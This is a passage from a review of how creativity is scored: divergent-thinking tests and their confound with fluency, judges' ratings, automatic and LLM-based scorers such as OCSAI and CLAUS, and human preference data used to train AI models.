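*Discretion and contextual influences on creative thinking* gives realistic figures for the formula. Its participants produced an average of 53.5 ideas over six tasks, with a standard deviation of 22.5. If one idea in five is unique, the correlation between the originality total and the number of ideas is .84, and if three in ten are, it is .90. For the first task alone, the correlation is only .58 if one idea in five is unique. Adding tasks usually makes a test more reliable, but here it also makes the originality total correlate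 more strongly with the number of ideas.

This is the clearest case in creativity research of a score that scorers can agree on almost perfectly but that largely reflects fluency, the number of ideas given, rather than creativity. The figures for agreement and for fluency come from different studies, so this conclusion rests partly on the fact that the rules leave scorers little to judge. In the model of irrelevant shared variance, fluency is the irrelevant trait, and the scoring rule itself gives it weight.

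Silvia and colleagues (2008) answer several defences of the tests. Torrance and others argued that creative people have a lot of ideas, so a good test should produce a high correlation between fluency and originality. That may be partly true, but it leaves no reason to report originality as a second score. It also doesn't show that prolific people have better ideas. Pellegrino and colleagues found a correlation of −.02 between fluency and the average rating of each person's ideas.

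Kyung Hee Kim, who defended the Torrance tests, pointed out that some of the drawing tasks control the number of responses. Silvia and colleagues replied that the drawing and verbal tests correlate at only .36, so the strengths of one cannot make up for the weaknesses of the other.

Mark Runco replied that originality scores still contain something reliable after fluency has been removed statistically. Silvia and colleagues think too little is left, though they accept that many studies have found small to medium effects of originality that are independent of fluency. Suppose an originality total has a reliability of .91, as in the study of six tasks, and correlates at .88 with an error-free count of ideas. Removing fluency takes away 77 per cent of the variance. Of the remaining 23 per cent, 9 percentage points are error, so the reliability of the remainder is about .60. If the original reliability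 is .86, as it was for uniqueness in the same study, this falls to .38. Runco is right that something can survive, but a researcher would need a long test to measure it well.

The psychologist Frank Barron recognised the underlying difficulty in 1965. *Back to the Basics* cites his remark that there is a practical demand for tests that can be scored without a rater, but that a creative act "must have an observer capable of embracing its complexity".

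### Rating only the best ideas

Silvia and his colleagues proposed returning to judges' ratings, but only of the two ideas that each person picks as their best. Everyone then contributes the same number of ideas, so a long list does not by itself raise a person's score.

*Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* scores an imaginary list of 13 uses for a cardboard box. Two don't count, because one repeats an earlier idea and the other is to feed the box to a car. The remaining 11 have an average rating of 2.9. The respondent picks a flowerpot, rated 3, and a tool for measuring a room, rated 5, which gives a top-two score of 4. If the researcher had used the two highest-rated ideas instead, the score would have been 4.5. Rarer ideas are not always rated higher. A basketball hoop, unique among 143 people, is rated 3, while a sled, which about four people thought of, is rated 4.

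To compare top-two with snapshot scoring, Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum had three new raters give each of the 226 students' lists a single score. They then related both kinds of score to personality, knowledge of the arts and college major.

| Outside measure | Two best ideas | Whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience (standardised effect) | .58 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness (standardised effect) | −.46 | −.29 |
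| Creative major (difference in standard deviations) | 1.66 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained by five personality traits | 48% | 16% |
| Variance explained by arts knowledge and major | 27% | 9% |

Top-two scores did better on every measure. The estimates are rough. For openness, the 95 per cent interval was .25 to .91 for the top two ideas and .13 to .53 for whole lists. The statistical model also corrects for unreliability, so correlations with the raw scores would be lower. Snapshot scoring needed 1,356 ratings, compared with 9,672.

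The raters who produced the top-two scores did not agree especially well. In Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty's *Don’t Throw the “Bad” Ideas Away!*, a reanalysis of the same data, the ICC for absolute agreement is .43 even for the average of all three raters. Some of that disagreement would be about how harshly each rater scored, which matters little when the same three people rate everyone. Still, a researcher choosing a rule by its agreement coefficient would have picked a count of unique answers over these ratings.

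### How many ideas to include

In 2013, Mathias Benedek and colleagues varied the number of top ideas they scored and the time people had to think. The test had three alternate uses tasks and three that asked for examples of something. Cronbach's alpha was .87 when they averaged every idea but below .60 when they used only the best one. Reliability rose with more ideas and more time, but validity, judged by correlations with outside measures, was highest with about three ideas and two to three minutes per task.

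The two studies in *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!* compare average scores for all of a person's ideas with scores for only their best ideas. In the first, 149 students had 30 seconds to think of uses for each of 13 objects, and software scored the answers by their distance in meaning from the object. The average of all ideas and the average of the best two were equally reliable, at .82. The average of the best two had a small relationship with openness, people's belief in their own creativity and their everyday creative activities, but the average of all ideas was unrelated to any of the three.

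Forthmann and colleagues also tried to make top scoring more reliable by using the weaker ideas as extra information. They sort each person's ideas from best to worst and fit a line:

idea's score = person's top level + slope × rank + adjustment for the object + error

Ranks count up from 0 for the best idea, so the line starts at the person's top level. Every idea helps determine the line, but a weak idea doesn't lower the starting point as it would lower an average.

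When they applied this to the ratings of the 226 students' uses for a brick and a knife, reliability rose to between .92 and .94, from .72 for the average of all ideas and below .64 for the two chosen ideas alone. An increase from .64 to .92 should raise correlations with other measures by about a fifth. Forthmann and colleagues report that the improvements were modest and would not have been statistically significant, but with so few people, a real gain of a fifth could easily go undetected. Some of the extra reliability may also be an artefact, because even random scores lie close to a line once sorted.

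*Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments* (Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of combining ratings, using answers from 300 people recruited online. The study tested each method's validity against everyday creative behaviour, belief in one's own creativity, and openness. Reliability again tended to rise with the number of ideas, and at least three were needed for decent reliability. Validity was highest for snapshot scores and for scores based on the three ideas that raters scored highest. This supports Benedek's figure of three. However, the good result for snapshots contrasts with Hass and colleagues' finding that untrained raters barely agreed about whole lists, so snapshot scoring seems to depend heavily on who does the rating.

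Choosing the best ideas by the raters' scores brings back some of the fluency problem. In Pellegrino and colleagues' data, the average of the best four ideas correlated at .57 with fluency. Someone with only four ideas has all of them counted, including the poor ones, while someone with twelve can drop the worst eight. Pellegrino and colleagues regard this as a real connection, since people need many ideas to have several very good ones. That argument is stronger here than for rarity scoring, because raters still have to like the ideas, so Ben's eight practical uses would gain him little.

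Letting people choose their own best ideas largely avoids the link with fluency, and Silvia and colleagues report modest and sometimes negative correlations between fluency and the resulting scores. But the scores then also depend on judgement, because a person with brilliant ideas may pick the wrong ones. Baer objects that a top-two score might predict creative work only because it measures judgement, not divergent thinking. The two abilities appear to be fairly separate, as a meta-analysis cited by Forthmann and colleagues found a correlation of only .13 between them. Whether including judgement is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher studying invention may want to measure both abilities, because an inventor needs to recognise a good idea as well as have one, but a researcher studying idea generation alone should let the raters choose.

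### What counts as an outside criterion

An outside criterion is a measure that does not come from the answers being scored. Openness to experience, a personality trait that involves imagination, curiosity and an interest in art, is popular because a questionnaire can measure it in minutes. Researchers also ask people about their creative activities and achievements, or use their field of study. The most convincing criterion would be the work people produce later, but collecting it takes years, and most participants are students who have not had time to achieve much.

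All of these are weak. Openness is different from creativity, and many open people never make anything. Questionnaires about achievement and everyday creativity rely on what people remember and choose to count, so someone who thinks of themselves as creative may score highly on several at once. Baer finds college majors even less convincing. Silvia's team classed majors such as fine arts, interior architecture and music performance as creative, which covered roughly 9 per cent of students, and classed all other majors as conventional. Baer points out that this kind of coding counts art history students as more creative than mathematics students. He suspects that the top-two scores measured something related to an interest in the arts.

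Measurement error in the criterion also hides real differences between scoring rules. In the reanalysis of the 226 students, the average rating had a reliability of .72 and the openness measure .73, so a true correlation of .40 between them would appear as .29.

The choice of criterion can decide which scoring rule looks better. In the same data, top scoring generally predicted openness and scores on tests of reasoning and of inventing strategies better than averaging did. Averaging better predicted verbal fluency, which the researchers tested by asking people to list as many animals, or words beginning with F, as they could. A criterion may itself reward people who produce a lot, so a rarity score could predict it without measuring originality at all. The fair test is whether the score predicts anything that the number of answers alone does not.

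### Whether there is a general ability to measure

Baer's main objection would make all these comparisons pointless. He argues that if there is no general creative ability, no way of scoring uses for a brick can measure it, however well raters agree. In his own studies, people who wrote creative poems were not much more likely than others to be creative at anything else, and the small correlations between fields tended to disappear once he removed the effect of intelligence.

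In *Creativity Lost in Simplification*, Benedek and Jauk argue that the evidence is against Baer. They cite cross-sectional studies, longitudinal studies and meta-analyses, all finding that divergent thinking predicts real creative achievement. This is good evidence that the tests measure something useful, but it does not fully answer Baer, because intelligence or an interest in the arts might produce some of the same correlations. To answer him, researchers would need to show that the scores predict achievement in unrelated fields, such as poetry and engineering, among people of similar intelligence.

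Silvia and colleagues concede that nearly all research with these tasks assumes a general trait of creativity, and that this assumption is probably wrong. They suggest that divergent thinking may matter mainly for beginners. Experienced writers rely on strategies and knowledge of their field, so a test of quick ideas may do little to predict which of them will write the best novel. If so, a scoring rule could be valid for schoolchildren and students, who supply most of the data, but nearly useless for professionals.

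### What judges' ratings of creative work contain

Baer would rather validate the tests against real products. The same students could write stories or make collages for experts to rate. This avoids waiting decades for achievements, but it means checking one set of human ratings against another.

In Long and Wang's review of 84 studies, ratings of creativity correlate well with ratings of novelty, as they should on almost any definition of creativity. But they are poorly separated from ratings of technical quality and of how much the judges like the work. Baer maintains that experts do distinguish creativity from technical goodness and neatness, and Amabile's collage studies mostly support him. But in another of her studies, creativity and technical quality correlated at .77. If both ratings had a reliability of .85, the correlation between the underlying judgements would be about .91.

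Creativity ratings can correlate strongly with novelty and still be biased towards technical quality. For example, if novelty and technical quality are unrelated, and judges give them weights of .8 and .6 when they rate creativity, the ratings will correlate at .80 with novelty and at .60 with technical quality.

The correlation with quality is ambiguous. Skilled people may have more creative ideas, or a judge who fills in every scale may give high marks on all of them to a story they like. Having different judges rate creativity, quality and liking would remove the second source of overlap, but polish would still influence each judge. Removing that influence requires changing the polish without changing the idea. Silvia's team did this to a small extent when they typed up the students' uses for a brick and corrected the spelling before raters scored them one by one. The raters who scored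 whole lists read the original handwritten sheets, including the spelling mistakes.

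## Studies of automatic scorers and LLM judges

Replacing raters with software removes the disagreement between them. A fixed formula gives an answer the same score every time, but this consistency does not show that the scores reflect creativity. Researchers therefore compare automatic scores with human ratings, and the result depends on what the human raters were agreeing about.

### Semantic distance

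Before large language models (LLMs), the most common automatic measure of originality was semantic distance, an estimate of how far apart in meaning an object and its proposed use are. Software counts which words occur near one another in a large collection of texts. It uses the counts to turn each word or phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that acts like an arrow. Arrows for phrases with similar meanings point in similar directions, so:

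semantic distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two arrows

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, give the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog to chase. The angle between "shovel" and this answer is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of .37, so the semantic distance is 1 − .37, or .63. For comparison, the distance from "coffee" to "drink" is .46, and from "coffee" to "write" it is .93.

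The formula scores an answer only on its remoteness, so "Purple Tuesday", the nonsense answer that earned a point for rarity, might score higher than any sensible use for a brick. Semantic distance also correlates only moderately with human ratings. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) cites single-answer correlations from .23 in Hebrew to .52 in English.

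### Scorers trained on human ratings

Newer scorers learn from answers that people have already scored. OCSAI (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) is an LLM with further training on about 27,000 scored answers to the alternate uses task. CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) is a different language model with the same kind of training on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Researchers can also give a general-purpose LLM the scoring instructions in a prompt, without this extra training.

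Saretzki, Knopf and their colleagues compared all three approaches on 49,391 German answers from 2,320 people. The average correlation with the mean human rating was .66 for OCSAI, .55 for GPT-4 with a prompt and .46 for CLAUS. The correlations differed widely between objects; in individual studies, OCSAI's ranged from .43 for car tyres to .91 for a brick. In the five datasets with at least three human raters, Saretzki and colleagues also treated each scorer as one more member of the panel. OCSAI fitted the rest of the panel best in two of the five and worst in one. They conclude that an LLM might replace a single rater, though not a whole panel.

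The earlier model of a rating, as a sum of creativity, an irrelevant trait, a personal standard and noise, shows what such a scorer can learn. Nobody can predict noise from the text of an answer. Personal standards largely cancel out when the training data come from many raters, although researchers can also fit a judge to one evaluator. That leaves creativity and the irrelevant trait, so a scorer that learned everything predictable would have a validity of:

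validity = a / √(a² + b²)

Under the loose rule, the trained scorer's validity is .91, compared with .80 for the panel of five, so a scorer can be more valid than the people who trained it. Under the strict rule, which gives a point for each detail, its validity is .50, the same as for an infinite panel, because the scorer learns whatever its raters shared.

Prompted LLMs do not reliably give the same answer the same score, because their output is usually partly random. Saretzki and colleagues noticed that scores could change over time and with the number of answers submitted together. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that three runs of the same judge on the same item were consistent only 40 per cent of the time, and that small changes to the prompt altered its judgements. Averaging several runs would make the scores more stable but would not remove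 any consistent bias.

### Elaborate answers from ChatGPT

A scorer can learn a shortcut that works on the answers it was trained on but fails on others. For example, if people who have original ideas also tend to describe them at length, the scorer can use length to predict the ratings. It may then overrate dull ideas from an LLM, which can describe any idea at length.

Domanti and colleagues tested whether automatic scorers overrate such answers. They asked 81 Italian psychology students for original uses for a shoe and a fork, with three minutes for each object, and gave ChatGPT-4o the same task in 81 separate chats. The students produced 1,265 valid answers and ChatGPT produced 3,548. After intensive training, two other university students scored all 4,813 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o also scored them.

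The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea and ran the three automatic scorers again. An earlier study by Arora and colleagues had used this method, reducing a three-line description of a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake to "Portable Zen Garden". The table gives the average scores, with human participants split into a less creative and a more creative half.

| Scorer | Answers | ChatGPT | Less creative half | More creative half |
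|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained students | Full | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | Full | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

When scoring the full answers, all three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT above both the more creative and less creative halves of the human group, while the trained students ranked it between the two halves. When scoring only the core ideas, all three scorers ranked the more creative half highest, although OCSAI's difference was not quite statistically significant. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for AI answers disappeared once they controlled for elaboration.

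That conclusion is too strong for OCSAI. Each scorer's own ratings determined which people counted as the more creative half, so all of ChatGPT's answers were compared with those of the people that scorer rated highest. A fairer comparison uses the midpoint of the two halves as the human average. ChatGPT's lead then falls from 0.28 to zero under CLAUS, and from 0.77 to a deficit of 0.35 when ChatGPT is the scorer, but under OCSAI it only shrinks from 0.21 to 0.14. Arora and colleagues likewise found that OCSAI still rated AI answers higher than human ones after the cut, although Domanti and colleagues present that result as a contrast to their own.

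Cutting an answer can remove part of the idea as well as the padding. For example, a portable Zen garden is less surprising without the shoe full of sand. No human raters scored the core ideas, so ChatGPT's remaining lead under OCSAI could be due to bias or to ideas slightly better than the average student's. Elaboration may also have swayed the two trained students.

### An ICC of .93 with almost no spread

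The trained students' scores had an ICC of .93, and 94 per cent of them were exactly 2. The 2s alone would not produce a high coefficient, so the students must also have agreed about the exceptions.

The published averages and standard deviations imply that the variance of the scores was only about 0.07. With an ICC of .93, the students could therefore have differed by one point on only about 50 to 90 of the 4,813 answers, depending on the version of the ICC. Nineteen answers scored between 4 and 5, and these alone account for a quarter to a half of the variance.

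Both students may have recognised a few ideas that really did stand out. Alternatively, training may have taught them to start from 2 and depart from it only for certain kinds of idea. They had practised until they were consistent and agreed with expert raters. Domanti and colleagues did not have an untrained pair score the same answers, so it is unclear whether training produced the agreement, or whether untrained raters would have disagreed more but used more of the scale. Either way, the scores cannot rank the roughly 4,500 answers that got a 2.

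This makes the comparison with OCSAI hard to interpret. OCSAI's correlation with the students' ratings was .28 overall and .59 for human answers alone. OCSAI rated ChatGPT's answers higher as a group than the human answers and the students did not, which would lower the overall figure. The students' scale also contributed to the low correlation, because they gave 98 per cent of ChatGPT's answers a 2 or less, which left almost no differences among those answers for any scorer to match.

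### The standards that LLM judges apply

LLM judges may also disagree with people because they value different things. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated this by asking six models to rate the importance of the 26 cues that Loewenstein and Mueller had found people use to recognise creative ideas. They used a scale from 1 to 7 and repeated each question 100 times.

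On average, the models treated 17 of the 26 cues as important. They rated novelty highest and gave little weight to context, such as whether a product is fashionable or has a famous brand. This is a lenient count because it includes every cue with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. The models differed so much that only 11 cues had a 95 per cent interval entirely above the midpoint.

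Lyu and colleagues then had the models and three trained people rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water.

| Model | Cues it treated as important | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | .52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | .49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | .46 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 14 | .46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | .41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | .41 |

The ratings of models with broader standards tracked people's ratings more closely. But with only six models, the cause could be something else GPT and Grok share. A model that gives high marks to everything would also rate more cues above the midpoint, so the number of cues may partly measure that tendency. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the cues a model rates as important may differ from those that affect its creativity ratings.

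Their last experiment avoids that problem by changing the information directly. They wrote descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, then added one sentence of context to some of them. The sentence raised 1,195 people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the LLMs' ratings by 0.01. A sentence about fashionability raised people's ratings by 0.33, and one about a brand name by 0.29.

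Whether this counts against the LLMs depends on how creativity is defined. If creativity belongs to the idea, the LLMs were right to ignore the sentence about the brand, because it changes nothing about how the product works, and people's response to it is irrelevant shared variance. If an idea is creative only when a community accepts it, the LLMs missed relevant information. Lyu and colleagues allow for both views, suggesting that insensitivity to context could help when screening scientific proposals, where an applicant's status should not matter, but could mislead a company choosing products for a market.

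### Panels of LLM judges

Researchers sometimes combine several LLMs into a panel and treat unanimity as a sign that a verdict can be trusted. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used three models to judge analogies and blends of unrelated things. One analogy compared barnacles living on blue whales to dust mites living in mattresses, and adapted the vacuum cleaner, which removes the mites, into a drone that grooms whales. The models assessed, among other things, whether the invention was coherent and whether it followed from the analogy.

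To check the panel, one of the researchers rated 60 items without seeing its verdicts. The panel's majority verdict matched the researcher's on 66 per cent of 150 judgements. It matched on 75 per cent of the 96 judgements where all three models agreed, which implies about half of the 54 where they split. A split panel was therefore a useful sign that the majority verdict was less likely to match the researcher's.

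Unanimity among the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Suppose each model matched the human 61 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes were independent. The majority would then match the human 66 per cent of the time, which is the figure observed, but all three models would agree with each other on only about 29 per cent of questions. They actually agreed on 64 per cent. The models evidently shared some way of judging that the human did not, and adding more models of the same kind would not correct it. The human might equally have been at fault, as Schapiro and colleagues used one of themselves as the only human rater.

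### Untrained raters and the amount of ink

Unlike Domanti and colleagues, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used many untrained raters in *PainterBench*. They gave 14 LLMs an incomplete shape and a set of drawing tools and asked for the most original drawing that included the shape. Online workers rated the creativity of 2,100 AI drawings and 300 human ones, with 12 people rating each drawing.

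Krippendorff's alpha for individual raters was only .25, but the average of 12 raters had a reliability of .80, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. This makes the low alpha much less alarming. The averages clearly separated the models, from .35 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to .81 for GPT-6 Astra on a scale from 0 to 1. The human drawings averaged .41.

The researchers first tried AuDrA, an existing scorer trained on people's ratings of human drawings. Its scores correlated with the amount of ink on the page at .69 for human drawings and .86 for the AI drawings, so on the AI drawings it was mostly measuring how much the model had drawn. A scorer can use ink as a shortcut, just as it can use the length of a written answer. Claude Opus 5 typically finished its main figure early and then filled the background with texture, and people tended to give lower ratings to those of its drawings that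 had more ink.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender then adapted a scorer of their own using ratings of AI drawings. On drawings not used to adapt it, its scores correlated at .85 with the average human ratings. But they also correlated at .70 with the amount of ink, compared with .40 for the human ratings. The .70 and .40 are different kinds of correlation, so the true gap may be smaller, but it suggests that a scorer can match people closely overall and still rely on ink more than they do.

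Ratings of single drawings also miss repetition across drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 92 of its 150 drawings a title containing "cosmic". Each person rated drawings one at a time, so even perfect agreement among the raters would not have revealed this.

### Judging research proposals

Agreement is harder to reach when the task requires expertise and nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether LLMs can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The test covers more than creativity, since quality here includes whether a project is worthwhile and feasible, but it raises the same problem of using human opinion as the standard.

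Ten researchers scored 135 LLM-written proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the study compared each researcher's scores only with those of the two researchers in the other pair, because partners' scores were no longer independent after the discussion.

| Judgements included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
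|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose from 53 to 68 per cent when discussion was combined with a filter that kept only confident judgements. The final test also kept only pairs where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic explains that the team looked for cases where people agree because it is unclear what the correct answer should be when they disagree.

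The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 41 per cent of the time. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. Some mistakes came from the order of the two proposals, since reversing it changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Others came from models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions.

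Every model except Fable 5, including those released after it, scored within the range that guessing would produce. A score reliably below chance would suggest that the model favours something that researchers dislike, but with so few pairs, even the lowest score, 41 per cent, could easily have arisen by chance.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

A machine judge could in principle match people's choices more often than people match each other's, because it could predict the consensus without adding the individual errors that a second person's choices contain. Researchers nevertheless often treat agreement between people as the most that a machine can achieve. If two people agree on 77 per cent of proposals, for example, they expect no machine to match people more often than that.

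Suppose each researcher has probability p of picking the proposal that most of the profession would prefer, and their errors are independent. Two researchers will then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 77 per cent of the time, p is about 87 per cent. A machine that always picked the profession's favourite would therefore match a single researcher's choices about 87 per cent of the time, well above the supposed ceiling of 77 per cent.

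A scorer's ratings can correlate with a panel's average rating by at most the square root of that average's reliability. The expected correlation for a new rater of the same kind as the panel is lower, at √(reliability of one rater × reliability of the average). The table compares these figures with the automatic scorers' correlations. The figures for Domanti and colleagues' study are based on the assumption that its .93 is the reliability of the two students' average.

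| Study | Reliability of the average | Limit for any scorer | Expected for one new rater | Automatic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domanti and colleagues, human answers | .93 | .96 | .90 | .59 (OCSAI) |
| Lyu and colleagues | .71 | .84 | .57 | .52 (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender | .80 | .89 | .45 | .85 (adapted scorer) |

GPT-4.1 mini was about as close to Lyu and colleagues' panel as one more trained person would be. The adapted drawing scorer was far closer to the crowd's average than a single member was, but did not exceed the limit set by the crowd's agreement. OCSAI looks poor compared with the two students, but their limit is high because they agreed so closely, and they may have been following a rule that nobody else uses. Training a panel to agree raises the limit whether or not it makes the ratings more valid.

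The limit is useful when the aim is to predict a particular panel's ratings, for example when a researcher runs out of money for raters halfway through a study. A correlation above the limit would then suggest that the scorer had seen the test data or had learned the panel's random errors.

Agreement with people is misleading when the aim is to measure creativity. With the panel that gave a point for each detail, a scorer that copied both the creativity and the detail in the ratings would correlate at .98 with the panel's average, while one that measured creativity perfectly would correlate at only .49. A researcher who chose the scorer that agreed more with people would pick the wrong one, and a developer who used its scores as rewards would be training a model to add detail. The same thing could happen with Lyu and colleagues' products if a brand name has nothing to do with creativity,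 because LLMs that ignored the name would agree less with people than LLMs that gave higher scores because of it.

Selecting which pairs to include also changes the limit. The 77 per cent in the test of research proposals applies to the pairs that survived the filters, whereas agreement across all the researchers' first judgements was 53 per cent, barely above chance. Reaching 77 per cent on the selected pairs would show that a machine can recognise clear cases, but not that it can judge the proposals that divide experts, where help might be most valuable. The human figures might also change if the researchers had more time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

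Scoring against an outside criterion would avoid the ceiling. *TastyBench*, another test of judgement about research, has models predict how quickly papers will gather citations, which does not require any panel to agree. But citations also reward fashionable topics and well-known authors, and *TastyBench* describes them as probably a flawed measure of good research.

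## Studies of human preference data used for AI

*TASTE* tested models only on pairs of proposals that experts had clearly told apart. AI developers make similar choices on a much larger scale when they collect human feedback to train and test their models.

### How preferences become labels

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, or rate a single answer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this procedure assumes that people have preferences about the answers, that the task captures them, and that combining the responses recovers the truth when people disagree.

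Many reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, as does one that Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If 51 out of 100 people prefer A to B, a gap of 0.04 between the model's scores for A and B fits their choices. If 99 prefer A, the gap is 4.6. But developers often keep only the majority's choice, which is A in both cases. Training on that label alone pushes the two scores as far apart as the model allows, even if A won by only two votes.

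Developers who collect human preference data face the same decisions as psychologists who score creativity tests: whom to ask, how many people to ask, what rule to give them and what to do when they disagree. Four recent datasets differ in these choices. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had online workers rate answers to open-ended requests, while *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) had experts score business ideas. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements of creative writing, and Jin and colleagues compared answers that included images, video and sound.

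| Dataset | People judging each item | Instructions | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 25 online workers | General quality scale; follow intuition if unsure | Kept every rating |
| Hirota and colleagues | Experts from a pool of 4 to 12 in each field | Rubric for six qualities | Kept every score |
| Ying and colleagues | 3 trained raters | Eight hours of training and a four-level rubric | Kept only pairs with a clear enough winner |
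| Jin and colleagues | 3 of the researchers | A written criterion for each comparison | Removed samples without consensus |

### Following a rule or giving an opinion

A developer has to decide what to ask of raters before choosing how to handle their disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the developer writes a rule and asks all raters to apply it, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, the developer asks for each rater's own view.

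A prescriptive instruction for the brick answers might be to give a 5 only to a surprising use that would also work. A rater who loves the dance floor for snails but doubts that snails would use it should then mark it down. A rule that adds a point for every detail is also prescriptive. A descriptive instruction would ask only how creative the rater finds the idea. Amabile's technique is descriptive because her judges use their own idea of creativity.

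Low agreement between raters who are applying the same rule means that the rule is unclear or someone has made a mistake, and the developer should try to fix the problem. But if raters are giving their own opinions, their differences may be what the developer wanted to know about, and discarding them would remove any valid disagreement from the data.

Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A company checking whether answers follow its policy needs one rule, and the labels will be only as good as that rule. A company that wants a story-writing assistant to suit many readers needs to know how their tastes differ, although it must still decide how to combine them. The worst option is to mix the two by asking people what they like and then treating the minority as mistaken, because the dataset would then look like a record of public taste while leaving out much of the public's disagreement.

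### Twenty-five ratings of each answer

With only three raters, a two-to-one split could come from an evenly divided public or from one person's mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected 25 judgements of each item. They chose 50 requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as one for a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service. To get a varied set of answers, they sorted many models' answers to each request into 15 groups and took one from each. Online workers rated the overall quality of these 750 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs of answers. In all, 2,296 people gave 31,250 judgements.

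The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 2.32 when people spread evenly over five options. Disagreement was common, and for some pairs all five options, from "much better" to "much worse", had almost equal support. But entropy ignores the order of the options, as Krippendorff's alpha does when it treats scores as unordered categories. An answer's entropy is 1.00 whether raters split evenly between 4 and 5 or between 1 and 5, so high entropy can reflect only mild disagreement. The workers also judged quality in general, so some may have been disagreeing about usefulness or length rather than creativity.

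Jiang and colleagues then correlated the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and two LLM judges, each tested with two sets of instructions. The table gives the average correlations for all answers and for those that raters disagreed on most.

| Answers | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | .33 | .31 |
| 120 with the highest entropy | .29 | .29 |
| 60 with the highest entropy | .18 | .28 |
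| 30 with the highest entropy | −.07 | .07 |
| 30 where the fewest people chose the most popular rating | .38 | .19 |

They conclude that automatic scores match people's ratings less well where people disagree. In the last row, however, the reward models did slightly better than on the full set, so the result depends on how one defines disagreement. A correlation from only 30 answers can also easily be .35 too high or too low.

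Some decline would occur even if the models judged every answer equally well. Answers that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, so there is less difference between them for a model to predict. If their averages had half the usual spread, a correlation of .33 would fall to about .17 for that reason alone. Their averages are also less exact. When people's ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.28 points.

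The same difficulty affects Jiang and colleagues' finding that correlations are lower among answers with similar average ratings. Choosing answers with similar ratings removes most of the variation that a correlation depends on. The researchers suspect that reward models score one answer far above another when people like both about equally, which would matter a great deal in training. A more direct test would measure the gap between the models' scores for such pairs.

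The models' overall results are weak. Correlations between individual reward models' scores and people's ratings ranged from .08 to .46. The average reward model did no better than a crude alternative, the probability a language model assigns to the text, which correlated at .36 with people's ratings. GPT-4o's scores correlated at .43 with the human averages when it was prompted to rate overall quality, but at .33 when it was prompted to rate how helpful, harmless and honest the answer was. The people had been asked to rate overall quality, so the second prompt gave the model a different standard from theirs.

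*Artificial Hivemind* takes its name from a separate claim, that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the evidence for this claim. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above .8 as a sign of repetition, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold. They still found heavy repetition in places. For example, 80.5 per cent of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Their criticism does not concern the human ratings.

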